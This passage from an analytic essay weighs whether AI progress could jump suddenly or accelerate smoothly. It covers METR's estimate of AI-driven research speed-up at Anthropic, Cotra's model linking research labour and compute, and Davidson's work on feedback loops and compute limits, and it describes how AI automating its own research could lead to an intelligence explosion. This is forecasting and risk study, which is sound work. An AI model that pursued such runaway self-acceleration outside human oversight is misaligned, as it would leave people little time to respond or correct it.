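Nuclear weapons were a huge discontinuity that some people predicted. In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. The first nuclear test took place five years later. Frisch and Peierls based their calculation on physics rather than on the earlier trend in explosives, which showed no sign of such a jump.

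Anthropic's recent progress shows that progress can be surprising without a jump. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about two. But a year of progress at twice the old rate puts a company only one year ahead of its old trend. Surprise also depends on who is forecasting. Six weeks before METR's report, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 already gave an estimate of 1.5 times or more.

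People who frequently test models can react to a gradual change while it is under way, even if they didn't expect it. They can prepare for a jump they predicted, but will have little time to react once it starts. The worst case is an ability that is both sudden and unexpected, and a failed extrapolation from a scaling curve doesn't by itself show that an ability was both.

### When one ability outweighs the average

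Defenders of discontinuity can reply that averages across abilities are the wrong measure, because AI research is the one ability that speeds up progress in all the others. A modest gain in it could matter more than a large rise in any average.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, develops this argument with numbers. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Capabilities improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. If overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods must be improving by more than twice the old rate. For example, if they normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

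speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

and with the same compute, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. If this acceleration feeds on itself, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

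A finding in Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) also favours this side. He describes a loop in which a higher ECI score brings more research labour, which increases total research effort and raises the score again. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the company's version of the index, and this apparently added far more labour than he had expected. A fairly ordinary rise in general capability thus seems to have had an unusually large effect on the ability that matters most.

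Gaining a single missing skill could make the effect larger still. If AI does a share f of research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. That factor is 10 at 90 per cent automation and 100 at 99 per cent. If methods supply half of normal progress, Cotra's formula gives an overall pace of about 2.1 times normal at 90 per cent automation and 5.5 times at 99 per cent. So if a new model suddenly acquired the skill needed for most of the last tenth of the work, the pace of progress would more than double again, and capabilities could be ten years ahead of the old trend in a little over two years.

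The evidence for the current speed-up is less solid than these calculations may suggest. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing axis is a problem here too, because "twice as fast" assumes that a point gained near the top of the index is worth as much as one gained lower down. A late move to reinforcement learning for reasoning may instead explain the speed-up, as nostalgebraist proposes.

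The best answer to the argument is that AI can speed up its own development without a discontinuity. AI's help with research can grow gradually, as it seems to have done at Anthropic. Suppose progress ran at two, four and then eight times its old rate in three successive years. The takeoff would be fast but continuous, covering 14 years of the old trend in three years without any single step that stood out from the acceleration before it.

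Compute may also limit the acceleration. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme version of this view, on which extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The findings don't test the moderate version he finds more plausible, on which compute caps progress at several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before but says it could still go either way.

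Some methods greatly improve efficiency only in large training runs, which would tie progress more closely to hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. AI researchers without more compute could not get the full benefit of such a method, however many ideas they had, so it would make a software intelligence explosion less likely. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how he guesses companies measure algorithmic progress.

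This answer is a stronger objection to the claim that takeoff would be sudden than to the claim that it would be fast. If AI research sped up several times over within a year or two, people would have little time to respond whether the curve jumped or steepened smoothly. But the danger would come from the feedback loop, which doesn't depend on emergent abilities. A jump on a scaling curve would strengthen the case if it supplied the last skill needed to automate research. Most of the evidence on emergence comes from arithmetic and multiple-choice exams, and it is weak evidence about whether such a skill would arrive suddenly.
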